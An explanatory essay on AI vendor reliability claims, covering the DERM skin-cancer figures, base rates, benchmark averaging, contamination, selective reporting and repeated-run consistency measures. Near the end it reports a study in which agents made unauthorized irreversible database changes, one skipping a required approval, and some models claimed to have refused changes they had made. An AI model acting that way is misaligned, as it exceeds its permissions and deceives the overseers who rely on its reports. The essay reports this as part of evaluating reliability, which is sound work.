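# What AI vendors should have to prove about reliability on specific tasks

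## What a reliability claim says and what it leaves out

A reliability claim is a seller's statement that a product gets its work right some share of the time. AI vendors often make claims such as "Our tool is 98% accurate" about software that reads medical scans, sorts job applications or answers legal questions. Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, advertised that figure until the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) challenged it in 2025. A buyer usually wants to know how often the product will do one particular job correctly on the buyer's own cases. A task-level claim answers this for a named system doing a defined job under stated conditions. The evidence a seller holds for the claim when making it is called its substantiation. A bare percentage is not a task-level claim, because nobody could test it without first asking what it refers to.

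### The parts of a testable claim

A percentage can leave a lot unanswered, as it does for DERM, an AI product from the British company Skin Analytics. DERM analyses close-up photographs of skin lesions and separates suspected cancers from harmless marks. When it won European approval to do this without a doctor checking its answers, the company's announcement, *DERM makes medical history as world's first autonomous skin cancer detection system*, gave it "a 99.8% accuracy rate in ruling out cancer", compared with 98.9% for dermatologists.

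The task here is ruling out cancer, which is not the same as detecting it, and the difference matters a great deal when the figures are worked out. *Skin Analytics DERM gets CE mark for autonomous cancer detection* (Alexander, 2025), a trade press report, gave "an accuracy rate of 99.8%" without mentioning ruling out. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) opens with an app claimed to detect melanoma with "99.8% accuracy", although the headline of the news story it cites still contained the words "in ruling out cancer".

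The next part of a reliability claim is the population of cases it covers. The fullest public account of DERM's population is in NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), an assessment by the body that advises Britain's National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and devices to use. The patients are adults whom a family doctor has already referred urgently, and about 6% of such referrals turn out to be cancer. Studies of DERM excluded between 15.6% and 27.4% of lesions, for reasons such as being obscured by hair or being on the palms, soles, nails or mucous membranes. One study included no people with black skin, and in another they made up 1% of participants. A clinic with different patients has to guess how well a figure from these cases applies to its own.

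The system and its version matter because vendors keep changing their products. Skin Analytics gave NICE data on 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 of them had both a reading from a recent version of DERM and the final outcomes needed to work out how many cancers the software caught. Versions can differ a lot, and a newer one may be better on only some kinds of case. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two releases of one commercial mammography reader. The older release gave its top risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%, but both gave it to about 45% of the cancers that surfaced between screenings.

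A tester also has to define an error, which means deciding who knows the right answer. If a surgeon removes a lesion, a laboratory test settles the diagnosis. For lesions that were not removed, one of the DERM studies relied on a single dermatologist's opinion, which made NICE's committee worry about bias. If that dermatologist was mistaken, a correct answer from the software was counted as an error. Defining an error is often even harder outside medicine. When a program summarises a contract and gets one date wrong, one tester will fail the summary and another will mark it 95% right.

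Reliability also depends on the conditions of use, above all whether a person reviews the output. NICE's outside assessors estimated that if DERM alone catches 95% of cancers, adding a health professional's review raises that to around 98%. But review also reduces discharges. At two NHS hospital trusts, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of the cases that DERM had marked for discharge. A vendor who quotes one figure should make clear whether it applies to the software alone or to the software with a reviewer.

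The claim should also include the date, because results on old cases may not hold on new ones. Researchers tested version 1.2 of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms, then ran it at 12 live sites without letting it affect care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the live cases differed enough from the old ones that the team had to reset the threshold at which the software flags a case.

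A complete claim might be that version 3 of the tool flags 95% of the lesions that biopsy later shows to be cancer, when used without a doctor's review on lens photographs of adults whom family doctors referred urgently in 2025. A tester could disprove this claim if it were false, which no one can do with "98% accurate".

### The model and the product around it

Much of the confusion comes from mixing up the model with the system. The model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. The system is what the buyer uses, which includes the model, its instructions, tools, data and settings, and sometimes hardware. Machine-learning researchers mostly test models to compare them with each other. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that this is poorly suited to high-stakes uses, where performance depends on the whole system.

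The version of DERM that NICE assessed uses a smartphone with a magnifying skin lens attached, and NICE noted that accurate results rely on trained staff taking good photographs. In June 2026 Skin Analytics (2026) launched DERM Zero, which builds on the same AI but delivers its decisions "directly from a standard smartphone". The model may well be identical, but the camera set-up is different, so a figure from the hospital product doesn't establish how reliable DERM Zero is. The same goes for a legal research tool or a customer-service agent that runs on another company's language model. The developer's test scores describe the model with the developer's settings, before the vendor added its own instructions and documents.

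Claims of general ability are even less useful for judging reliability on a specific task. A model may be capable of "expert-level reasoning" or score highly on a broad exam, but a buyer can't learn from either claim how often it makes errors when reading invoices.

Sellers can also imply claims without stating them. The FTC, which polices advertising in the United States, separates express claims, which an advertisement makes literally, from implied ones, which a reasonable consumer would infer. In its example, a mouthwash ad that says "prevents colds" makes an express claim, while one that says "kills the germs that cause colds" implies the same thing. In either case, the advertiser needs proof that the mouthwash prevents colds before the ad runs. By the same reasoning, a customer could fairly conclude from the name "AI lawyer" that a product does a lawyer's work about as well as a lawyer,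 even if the company gives no percentage. An implied claim like that is broader than most express ones and harder to substantiate.

### Four outcomes and the measures built from them

For any yes-or-no task there are four possible outcomes. A *true positive* is a case of the disease that the tool flags, and a *false negative* is one that it misses. A *false positive* is a healthy case that the tool flags by mistake, and a *true negative* is one that it correctly leaves alone. A table of the four counts goes by the name of *confusion matrix*, and the usual measures are all ratios of its entries (TP, FN, FP and TN for short):

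- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all cases, the share of all answers that are right.
- Sensitivity, or recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of true cases that the tool catches.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of non-cases that it leaves alone.
- Precision, or positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right.
- Negative predictive value = TN / (TN + FN), the share of all-clears that are right.

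Accuracy is the measure advertisers like, and it has the worst defect. It counts positive and negative cases together, so when one kind is rare, the score depends almost entirely on the other. *Skin cancer screening participation and impact on melanoma incidence in Germany* (Waldmann, Nolte and colleagues, 2012) describes a year of whole-body skin checks in one German state, in which doctors found 585 melanomas among 360,288 people. A program that always answered "no melanoma", whatever the photograph showed, would have had an accuracy of 99.84% on those people and a sensitivity of zero, because it would have missed every melanoma.

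This useless program always answers no, so its accuracy depends entirely on the mix of cases. Among urgent NHS referrals, it would be right 94% of the time about whether a patient had cancer of any kind. It would be right 74% of the time on the research images used in *Skin Cancer Machine Learning Model Tone Bias* (2024), about three-quarters of which were benign. Any accuracy figure therefore needs the always-no score beside it. A tool that cannot beat that score has not shown by its accuracy that it can tell one case from another.

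Accuracy also gives the two types of error equal weight. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that a false positive here means an unnecessary appointment and some anxiety, while a false negative can mean an untreated cancer. Deciding how many false positives to accept to avoid one false negative is a value judgement, and a vendor who reports only accuracy has made that judgement without stating it.

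### What 98% means when the condition is rare

A better-specified claim can still mislead. If a screening tool with 98% sensitivity and 98% specificity is used on 10,000 people, 1% of whom have the disease, it will correctly flag about 98 people and wrongly flag about 198, so only about a third of its positive results will be correct. If 5% have the disease, it will correctly flag about 490 and wrongly flag about 190, so about 72% of its positive results will be correct.

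| Of 10,000 people | 1% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 98 | 490 |
| False negatives | 2 | 10 |
| False positives | 198 | 190 |
| True negatives | 9,702 | 9,310 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 98% |
| Precision | 98 of 296, about 33% | 490 of 680, about 72% |

The tool has not changed between the columns, and its accuracy has not either. But at 1% two alarms in three are false, because 2% of a very large healthy group outnumbers 98% of a very small sick one. If *p* is the share of people with the disease, precision equals sensitivity × *p*, divided by the sum of sensitivity × *p* and (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*). On a test set that is half sick and half healthy, the formula gives 98%. A vendor who tests on such a set can honestly report that 98% of alarms were right, and the buyer who screens the general public will see 33%. (The always-no program, incidentally,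 scores 99% in the first column and so beats the tool on accuracy.)

In a large Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography, most of the women recalled for further tests did not have cancer, even though specificity was high. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises interim results of 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 women and 2.2% of women recalled, which means about 28% of recalls were cancer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the trial's specificity as 98.5%. The same calculation for standard reading by two radiologists gives about a quarter, so the 28% figure doesn't count against the AI. These results are for radiologists working with the software, not for the software alone.

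The same arithmetic shows why the words "in ruling out cancer" matter in the DERM announcement. NICE cites a study in which DERM, working without human review, had a sensitivity of 94.0% and a specificity of 73.3%. At those rates, if 600 of 10,000 urgent referrals were cancer, DERM would flag 564 of the cancers and miss 36. It would clear about 6,890 of the 9,400 non-cancers and flag the other 2,510. Its overall accuracy would be about 75%, and about 18% of the cases it flagged would be cancer. Yet 99.5% of the cases it cleared would be free of cancer, because few of the referrals are cancer and DERM misses few of those.

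Skin Analytics did not name its measure in the announcement, but "accuracy in ruling out cancer" reads most naturally as negative predictive value. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, reports similar values of that measure for a skin-cancer AI with this class of approval (99.5% for all skin cancers and 99.9% for melanoma), so the advertised number may be correct. But a buyer who hears only "99.8% accurate" will expect two wrong answers in a thousand, and at these rates would get about 250, an overall accuracy of about 75%. That is not shockingly low, since dermatologists judging from photographs in the same study did no better overall (97.0% sensitivity, 71.9% specificity). The figure is also unstable, since another study found a specificity of 45.0% for DERM, which would lower overall accuracy on the same referrals to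 about 48%.

### Why buyers cannot easily check

The FTC pays closest attention to claims about health and safety and claims that consumers would have trouble evaluating. For example, few people can measure whether a refrigerator cuts their energy bill by 25%, though anyone can judge whether a cola tastes good. AI accuracy claims are more like the refrigerator claim, and in some ways are even harder to check.

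The vendor normally holds the model and the test cases, so an outsider cannot see whether those cases resemble the buyer's or which ones the vendor left out. If the product runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can also replace the model overnight, and a buyer who tested it carefully in March may be using a different one by June. The errors that matter most are rare and hard to notice. A biopsy exposes a false alarm, but when a tool wrongly clears a patient, the mistake comes to light months later or never. At the rate in the German programme, one or two of every 1,000 people a practice screened would have melanoma, so a tool that missed half of the melanomas could look faultless for a long time. A buyer would need a large number of cases to assess how often such rare errors occur.

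Individual users are in an even worse position. ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) covers a study that tested ten consumer apps on photographs from nearly 200 patients. No app met the researchers' benchmarks for both spotting worrying lesions and ruling out harmless ones. One app missed all 20 melanomas, according to Angela Lamb, a dermatologist who did not work on the study. Someone who used that app to check a single mole would have been reassured and had no reason to doubt the result.

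Even with an expert committee and outside assessors, NICE could not settle the matter for DERM. Neither of the two main comparative studies had tested whether the software was equivalent to dermatologists, and NICE allowed its use on condition that the company collect three more years of evidence. A hospital or small business choosing software has far fewer resources, so most of the checking has to happen before the product reaches it. What should a vendor have to prove before it tells buyers how often its system gets a particular job right, how strong should the proof be, and who should supply it?

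## Why an average benchmark score can mislead a buyer

A vendor with no reliability figure for a specific task may cite a benchmark score instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI models. The advertised score may be an aggregate score, meaning an average over many tasks or even many benchmarks. Even a correct aggregate score can mislead a buyer about how often the product will do one particular job right.

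Researchers choose a benchmark's tasks and write the answer key. A developer runs a model on the tasks with certain tools and settings, then decides which results to publish. The model may have already seen some of the questions in training. Someone averages the results, and the buyer assumes that the average applies to a different product doing different work. Any of these steps can go wrong, but averaging is the easiest to follow because it can mislead a buyer even if everything else went well.

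### Averages and weights

A system that succeeds on 90% of cases in each of four tasks and 40% in a fifth has an average score of 80%. A buyer whose work is 70% the fifth task and 30% the other four should expect a success rate of 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 90 = 55%, while a buyer who never needs the fifth task should expect 90%. The expected success rate is the sum of each task's score multiplied by that task's share of the buyer's work. A published average isn't based on the buyer's shares. It may weight all tasks equally, or by how many questions the benchmark contains on each subject.

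A model can also have a high average and still do very badly on one task. An average of 80% across five tasks could mean four perfect scores and a zero. With ten tasks, even an average of 90% could include a zero, so a long list of tasks doesn't rule out a terrible result on one of them.

A model's accuracy can vary widely between tasks. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) tested 35 configurations of language models on routine office work, such as handling files, searching text and pulling figures out of spreadsheets and databases. The benchmark, KAMI, has 19 task templates. Each run includes 30 randomised versions of every template, and most models went through eight runs. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 74.6% overall. It got one of the file tasks right 30 times out of 30 in every run, but got one of the spreadsheet tasks right only 1 to 6 times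 out of 30.

The overall score was quite precise, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates compatible with the result) of 73.8% to 75.3%, but that doesn't help a buyer who needs the spreadsheet task, on which the success rate was about 10%. Choosing the model with the higher average can also be a mistake. With its reasoning mode switched off, Qwen3 14B, a smaller model from Alibaba, scored 16 points lower than Maverick overall but never failed a database task that Maverick got wrong almost half the time.

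| Successes in 240 attempts | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| A file task | 240 | 240 |
| A spreadsheet task | 201 | 1 |
| A harder spreadsheet task | 25 | 0 |
| A database task | 131 | 240 |
| Overall score, all 19 templates | 74.6% | 58.7% |

Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which created the benchmark and has an interest in showing that other benchmarks miss what businesses need. The models are also old now. Newer ones would probably do better on all of these tasks, but performance is still very uneven.

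OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports uneven results for the company's own coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October 2026 the agents finished, without human help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. From August to mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The 46% isn't an average of the other two figures, because they cover different periods and perhaps different sets of tasks. Still, a manager who expected a 46% success rate on each job would have been off by 33 percentage points on the first and 21 on the second.

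The 46% was up from 23% in March, but OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. Such a change can raise an average even if the agent hasn't improved on any task. Suppose an agent does only two kinds of work, and its scores stay at 79% on monitoring and 25% on serving code. If monitoring goes from 40% to 60% of its work, its average rises from about 47% to 57%.

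Averages are also reported more widely than the details behind them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gave the 46% average and the warning about the changing mix of tasks, but neither of the per-task rates. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put the contrast in the headline. A buyer who read only the first article would not learn how much the success rate depends on the task.

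### Whether the test measures the right ability

Changing the weights in a benchmark cannot make up for poorly chosen tasks. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into an ability, a task that stands in for it and a scoring method. In GSM8K, a well-known maths benchmark, the ability is mathematical reasoning in several steps, the task is answering school word problems, and the scoring method is an exact match with the right answer. A vendor who cites a high GSM8K score as proof of "strong reasoning" is assuming that word problems are a good stand-in for reasoning in general. The score is even weaker evidence that a model will make sound judgements on insurance claims.

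Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain-language request. About 78% defined the ability they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were contested. About 12% took all their questions from easily available data. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

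Benchmark questions chosen for convenience can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a maths competition that bans calculators. Its question writers pick numbers that people can handle by hand, so a model's AIME score would not predict how well it does with larger numbers, which would matter to an accountant.

The review is limited to papers published up to 2024, and its reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them assessed the same paper (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). It also counts design weaknesses without measuring how much each one distorts a score, so a benchmark with a vague definition might still predict a buyer's results quite well.

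In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether the benchmarks measure what they claim to. Benchmarks that measure the same ability should rank the models in a similar order, and benchmarks for different abilities should agree less. But rankings on "reasoning" benchmarks agreed with rankings on "knowledge" benchmarks about as well as rankings within each group agreed with each other. A vendor who quotes a high score for each may therefore be giving the buyer the same information twice.

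Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks that used multiple-choice questions, short answers scored by exact matching, and free answers graded by another language model. They found that a shared format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. A buyer who needs free-form reports should therefore be wary of multiple-choice results, even on the right topic.

Some benchmarks may not measure what they are labeled as measuring. One question in BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might one that misreads the question. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracks scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks, and that BBQ is often the only bias result in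 recent commercial model releases. An employer who took a good BBQ score as evidence that a hiring tool treats men and women alike could be relying mostly on a measure of reading ability.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

Even with well-chosen tasks, a benchmark needs a correct answer key. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a system that is always right will score 95%, and a system that reproduces some of the key's mistakes can beat it. These errors hardly matter when systems score around 50%, but vendors like to advertise scores near the top of the scale, where the errors can be as large as the differences between products.

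Agents, which use tools and take several steps to finish a job, are harder to mark. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks, in which seven had flawed tasks and seven had flaws in how they judged success. In one test, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Language models acting as judges also made arithmetic mistakes. These errors can raise or lower a score, so a buyer can't correct for them by subtracting a few points.

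Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or their answers. It usually pushes scores up, because the model can recall an answer without being able to work it out. Roig describes an experiment by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor with GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, on programming problems from the website Codeforces. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems that had appeared before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later. Memorisation is a much better explanation for this fall to zero than a change in the problems, which could explain a small drop.

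A contaminated score, meaning one inflated by overlap between training and test data, is most misleading for buyers whose material is too new to have been in the training data, such as last month's invoices. Nearly all buyers have such material. They also have trouble finding out whether a score is contaminated. Roig reports that when other researchers checked in October 2024, only 9 of 30 prominent models came with information about this overlap.

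One remedy is to change the questions every time. KAMI randomises the values in its questions and the contents of the files, so a model cannot pass by remembering earlier answers. This is an improvement, but a developer could still train a model on the published templates, making it better at those 19 kinds of question without making it better at office work in general.

### Which results the developer publishes

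A developer chooses which benchmarks to report, which version of a model to report on, and sometimes which of several attempts to use, so the selection can be misleading even when each result is genuine.

Chance alone can inflate the best of many scores. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, all with a true success rate of 80%, and tests each on its own random set of 500 questions. A typical score will be off by about 1.8 points in either direction. The best of the 27 will on average be about twice that far above the true rate, at around 83.6%. If the developer publishes only that score, buyers will think the model is nearly four points better than it is.

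Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that shows people answers from different models and asks which is better (El Filali and Bedar, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, 2026). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before it released Llama 4. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that it invited all developers to submit models, and that the process was not unfair to the rest just because one developer chose to test more.

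That reply addresses fairness between developers. It doesn't help the buyer, because the best of 27 noisy scores tends to be too high even if every company had the same chance to try 27 times. Testing many versions and keeping the best is ordinary product development, and some of the 27 were presumably better than others. The problem is using the same results both to pick the winner and to advertise it. Retesting the chosen version on fresh questions or votes would remove most of the inflation.

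Choosing which benchmarks to run can have a similar effect without any trick. When Alibaba launched its Qwen3 models, it published results for the small Qwen3 4B next to those for Qwen2.5 72B, its much larger predecessor. The small model scored higher on seven of the eight benchmarks that had results for both, most of them tests of mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. On Roig's office tasks, the older model scored 71.1%, while the small one scored 50.5% with reasoning mode on and 37.8% with it off. Alibaba's figures could all be correct, but most came from tests of a different kind of work.

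### From the tested system to the buyer's product

Most agents need a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and take several steps. Vendors usually build their own, and small details can greatly change the results. When Roig gave one column in a database task a clearer name and told the models to look up the database's layout first, their average rose from 19.6 successes out of 30 to 29.3. Similar hints on a harder task had mixed effects, and in one comparison the model with the best overall score fell from 71.7% to 56.2%. It began to capitalise values that should have stayed in lower case. A buyer could not have predicted either change from the models' published scores.

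Benchmark designers often respond to doubts about a score by adding more tasks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out when this helps. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. For a ranking of models, it is

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s))

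Here M is the variation from lasting differences between models, T is the variation from some models doing better on particular tasks, and S is the variation from some models working better with particular scaffolds. E is leftover noise, *t* is the number of tasks and *s* is the number of scaffolds. As *t* grows, the terms with T and E shrink towards zero, but S/s stays the same. If M and S are equal and the benchmark uses one scaffold, reliability can't exceed 0.5, however many tasks it has. A second scaffold would raise that limit to about 0.67.

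Hardy and colleagues used almost 30,000 test runs to estimate the reliability of model rankings on nine agent benchmarks. Reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and adding infinitely many tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark that already has 300 tasks, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had results from only two or three scaffolds.

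When Hardy and colleagues ranked complete systems instead, each a model with its scaffold, the reliability of the ranking was between 0.935 and 0.994. This helps a buyer if the vendor tested the product it sells. If the vendor quotes a score that someone else got by running the same model in a different scaffold, the buyer has to rely on the ranking of models, which is much less reliable. Hardy and colleagues also found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, and a buyer needs the score to estimate how many claims the software will process wrongly.

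The test may also differ from the job in who uses the system. Many customer-service benchmarks have a language model play the customer, because real people are slow and expensive. Caban cites research in which an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real users, the simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

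Caban argues that faults in agent tests compound. If creating the tasks loses 30% of the valid signal, simulating users loses 20% and judging the answers loses 25%, then at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% is left. The percentages are invented for illustration, and Caban presents the formula as a conceptual bound, not a theorem. Caban also could not quantify the loss from judging for any of the benchmarks examined. A buyer therefore can't multiply an advertised score of 80% by 0.42 to get a better estimate. But Caban is right that careful work at one stage does not make up for mistakes at another. If the tasks are wrong, even perfect judges would only be measuring performance on the wrong tasks.

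### What aggregate scores are good for

Aggregate scores still have some value. El Filali and Bedar distinguish three uses of evaluation: checking that a change has not broken a model, ranking models so that users can choose one, and measuring abstract abilities such as reasoning. They consider the third use the most fragile. For ranking, they argue that the only robust signal is an order that stays stable across a broad group of tests. A score averaged over many benchmarks is one free way for a buyer to get such an order.

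The correlations that Desai and colleagues found also support using average scores. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" scores rank models the same way, that is awkward for a benchmark's designers but somewhat reassuring for a buyer, because a model that does well on most capability tests will probably be a decent candidate for a job nobody has tested. The patterns were similar among models released before and after October 2024, so they were not peculiar to one generation.

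Roig is more sceptical and calls even a broad average an unreliable guide to performance on office tasks. As evidence, Roig compares KAMI with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which at the time combined ten benchmarks of science, mathematics, programming and tool use. But Roig's own figures support a milder conclusion. Across the 24 model configurations with both scores, the rank correlation is about 0.56, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. Much of the disagreement comes from two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, and without them the correlation is about 0.86. The two scores also agree on the best and worst models.

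Broad testing can also be a better use of money. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks, rather than using one, raises the reliability of a general model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running all nine in full cost more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each would cost roughly $8,000 and give a reliability of 0.71. However, a plain average may not be the best way to combine the results. Hardy and colleagues found that rankings based on a plain average had a mean agreement of 0.46 with rankings from four outside benchmarks, compared with 0.79 for a statistical estimate that allowed for differences between tasks and scaffolds. Each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

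How much harm misleading scores do depends on how buyers use them. Many buyers may already treat benchmarks as a rough filter and run their own trials, in which case a flattering average would waste some of their time but do little other harm. Others may put the score straight into their purchasing documents. None of these studies followed a purchase from the advertised score to the results at work, so while there is strong evidence that the scores can mislead buyers, the evidence that they have done so is much weaker.

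Few organisations can test dozens of models, so it is reasonable to use scores to make a shortlist, but the list should be fairly long. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the second-lowest index score of the 24 configurations and the second-highest on KAMI, so a strict cut-off would have removed one of the best candidates for the office tasks. Roig recommends testing the candidates on the buyer's own application in two stages, with 60 attempts per task to eliminate the weak ones and another 180 for the two or three that remain.

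## Measuring whether a system succeeds on the same task every time

A buyer testing a product will usually run each case once and count the successes. That gives a success rate, but it doesn't show whether the product would get the same cases right again. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and even when a tester switches this off, small differences in how servers do the arithmetic under load can change the output. As a result, an agent may approve a refund request and later refuse an identical one.

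### Two systems with the same average

Suppose two systems are each right 90% of the time. System A always fails the same tenth of its tasks and gets the others right every time. System B has a one-in-ten chance of failing any task. A test that runs every task once will give both a score of about 90%.

Pass^k, the chance that a system succeeds on all *k* attempts at the same task, distinguishes the two systems. A's pass^8 is 0.90 because it never fails on nine-tenths of its tasks. B has a 90% chance of succeeding on each attempt, so its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

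A buyer can plan around A's failures. If A always gets group bookings wrong, staff can handle those and leave the rest to A. B's next error could be anywhere, so the buyer has to check everything or put up with the errors. Repetition can fix random errors, however. If the buyer runs B three times independently and takes the majority answer, it will be right about 97% of the time, while doing the same with A won't help. Majority voting suits reading an invoice total much better than issuing a refund, which the system should only do once.

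*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all k attempts. Its test has agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the shop's tasks in one attempt, but on only about 25% in all eight attempts.

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs a task *n* times, counts the *c* successes, and works out what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contain only successes:

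pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With four successes in five runs, four of the ten possible groups of three contain no failure, so the task's pass^3 is 0.4. The tester then averages over tasks. Raising the overall success rate to the power *k* would wrongly give A the same 0.43 as B.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It rises with more attempts, while pass^k falls, and B's pass@8 is almost exactly 1. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the gap between pass@k and the single-attempt rate reveals solutions that a model can produce but does not produce consistently. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works, but it greatly overstates reliability if nobody checks the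 output. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, pass@3 scores were two to three times as high as pass^3 scores.

### Recent models on business tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. The tasks included changing hotel bookings, updating insurance claims and giving bank employees access to software. Every attempt started with a fresh copy of the company's records and counted as a success only if the agent made the right changes and no others.

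| Model | Success in one attempt | Success in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had almost the same average success rate, but Astra was much more consistent. These figures imply that about 80% of Astra's successful runs came from tasks it got right every time, compared with about 31% of Kimi-K3's. On its remaining tasks, Kimi-K3 succeeded about 48% of the time. A buyer who saw each model succeed once would have much better grounds for expecting Astra to repeat its success, although Astra succeeded every time on fewer than half of the tasks.

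Other tests have found a similar mixture of fixed and random failures. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one of Anthropic's Sonnet models passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, failures on one group of tasks kept recurring. Eleven of 13 agents got no task in that group right on all three attempts.

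Harmful errors may be harder to catch because they can be both rare and random. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, gave nine models 20 customer-service and IT tasks and checked the database after each of 2,128 runs for irreversible changes the agent wasn't authorized to make. In one task, the agent had to wait for a committee's approval before making a change, but Claude Opus 4.6 went ahead without it in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single test run has an 84% chance of missing the problem, and five runs have a 43% chance.

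No model damaged the database on every run of any task. In Khurdi's first group of models, 13 combinations of model and task caused damage, but a single run of one of these combinations caused none 80% of the time on average. A second group, meant to confirm the results, had only five such combinations, too few by Khurdi's own standard. Khurdi also found that models from one family sometimes reported refusing the change when they had made it, so a tester who read only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal.

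### Four dimensions and twelve measures

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only part of what buyers mean by reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and splits them into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Measures |
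|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome across runs; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of time and money |
| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail; when data formats change; when the user rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination (higher confidence on successes than on failures); Brier score |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; mildness of the violations that occur |

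Four of the formulas matter most to a buyer:

- Outcome consistency = the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do.
- Prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded instructions / accuracy on the original ones, with a maximum of 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.
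- Calibration = 1 − Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |*y*ᵦ − *c*ᵦ|. The tester sorts the *N* results into groups by stated confidence. For each group, *n*ᵦ is its size, *y*ᵦ the share of successes and *c*ᵦ the average confidence. Tasks with 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time.
- Brier score = 1 − the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence on a task and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. (The usual Brier score is the average itself, so that lower is better.)

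An agent's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. Suppose two agents are each right 70% of the time. One always states 70% confidence, while the other states 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. The first is perfectly calibrated, and the second scores only about 0.88 for calibration but is far more useful, because staff can check just the low-confidence cases. The Brier score reflects this difference, at 0.79 for the first agent and 0.97 for the second.

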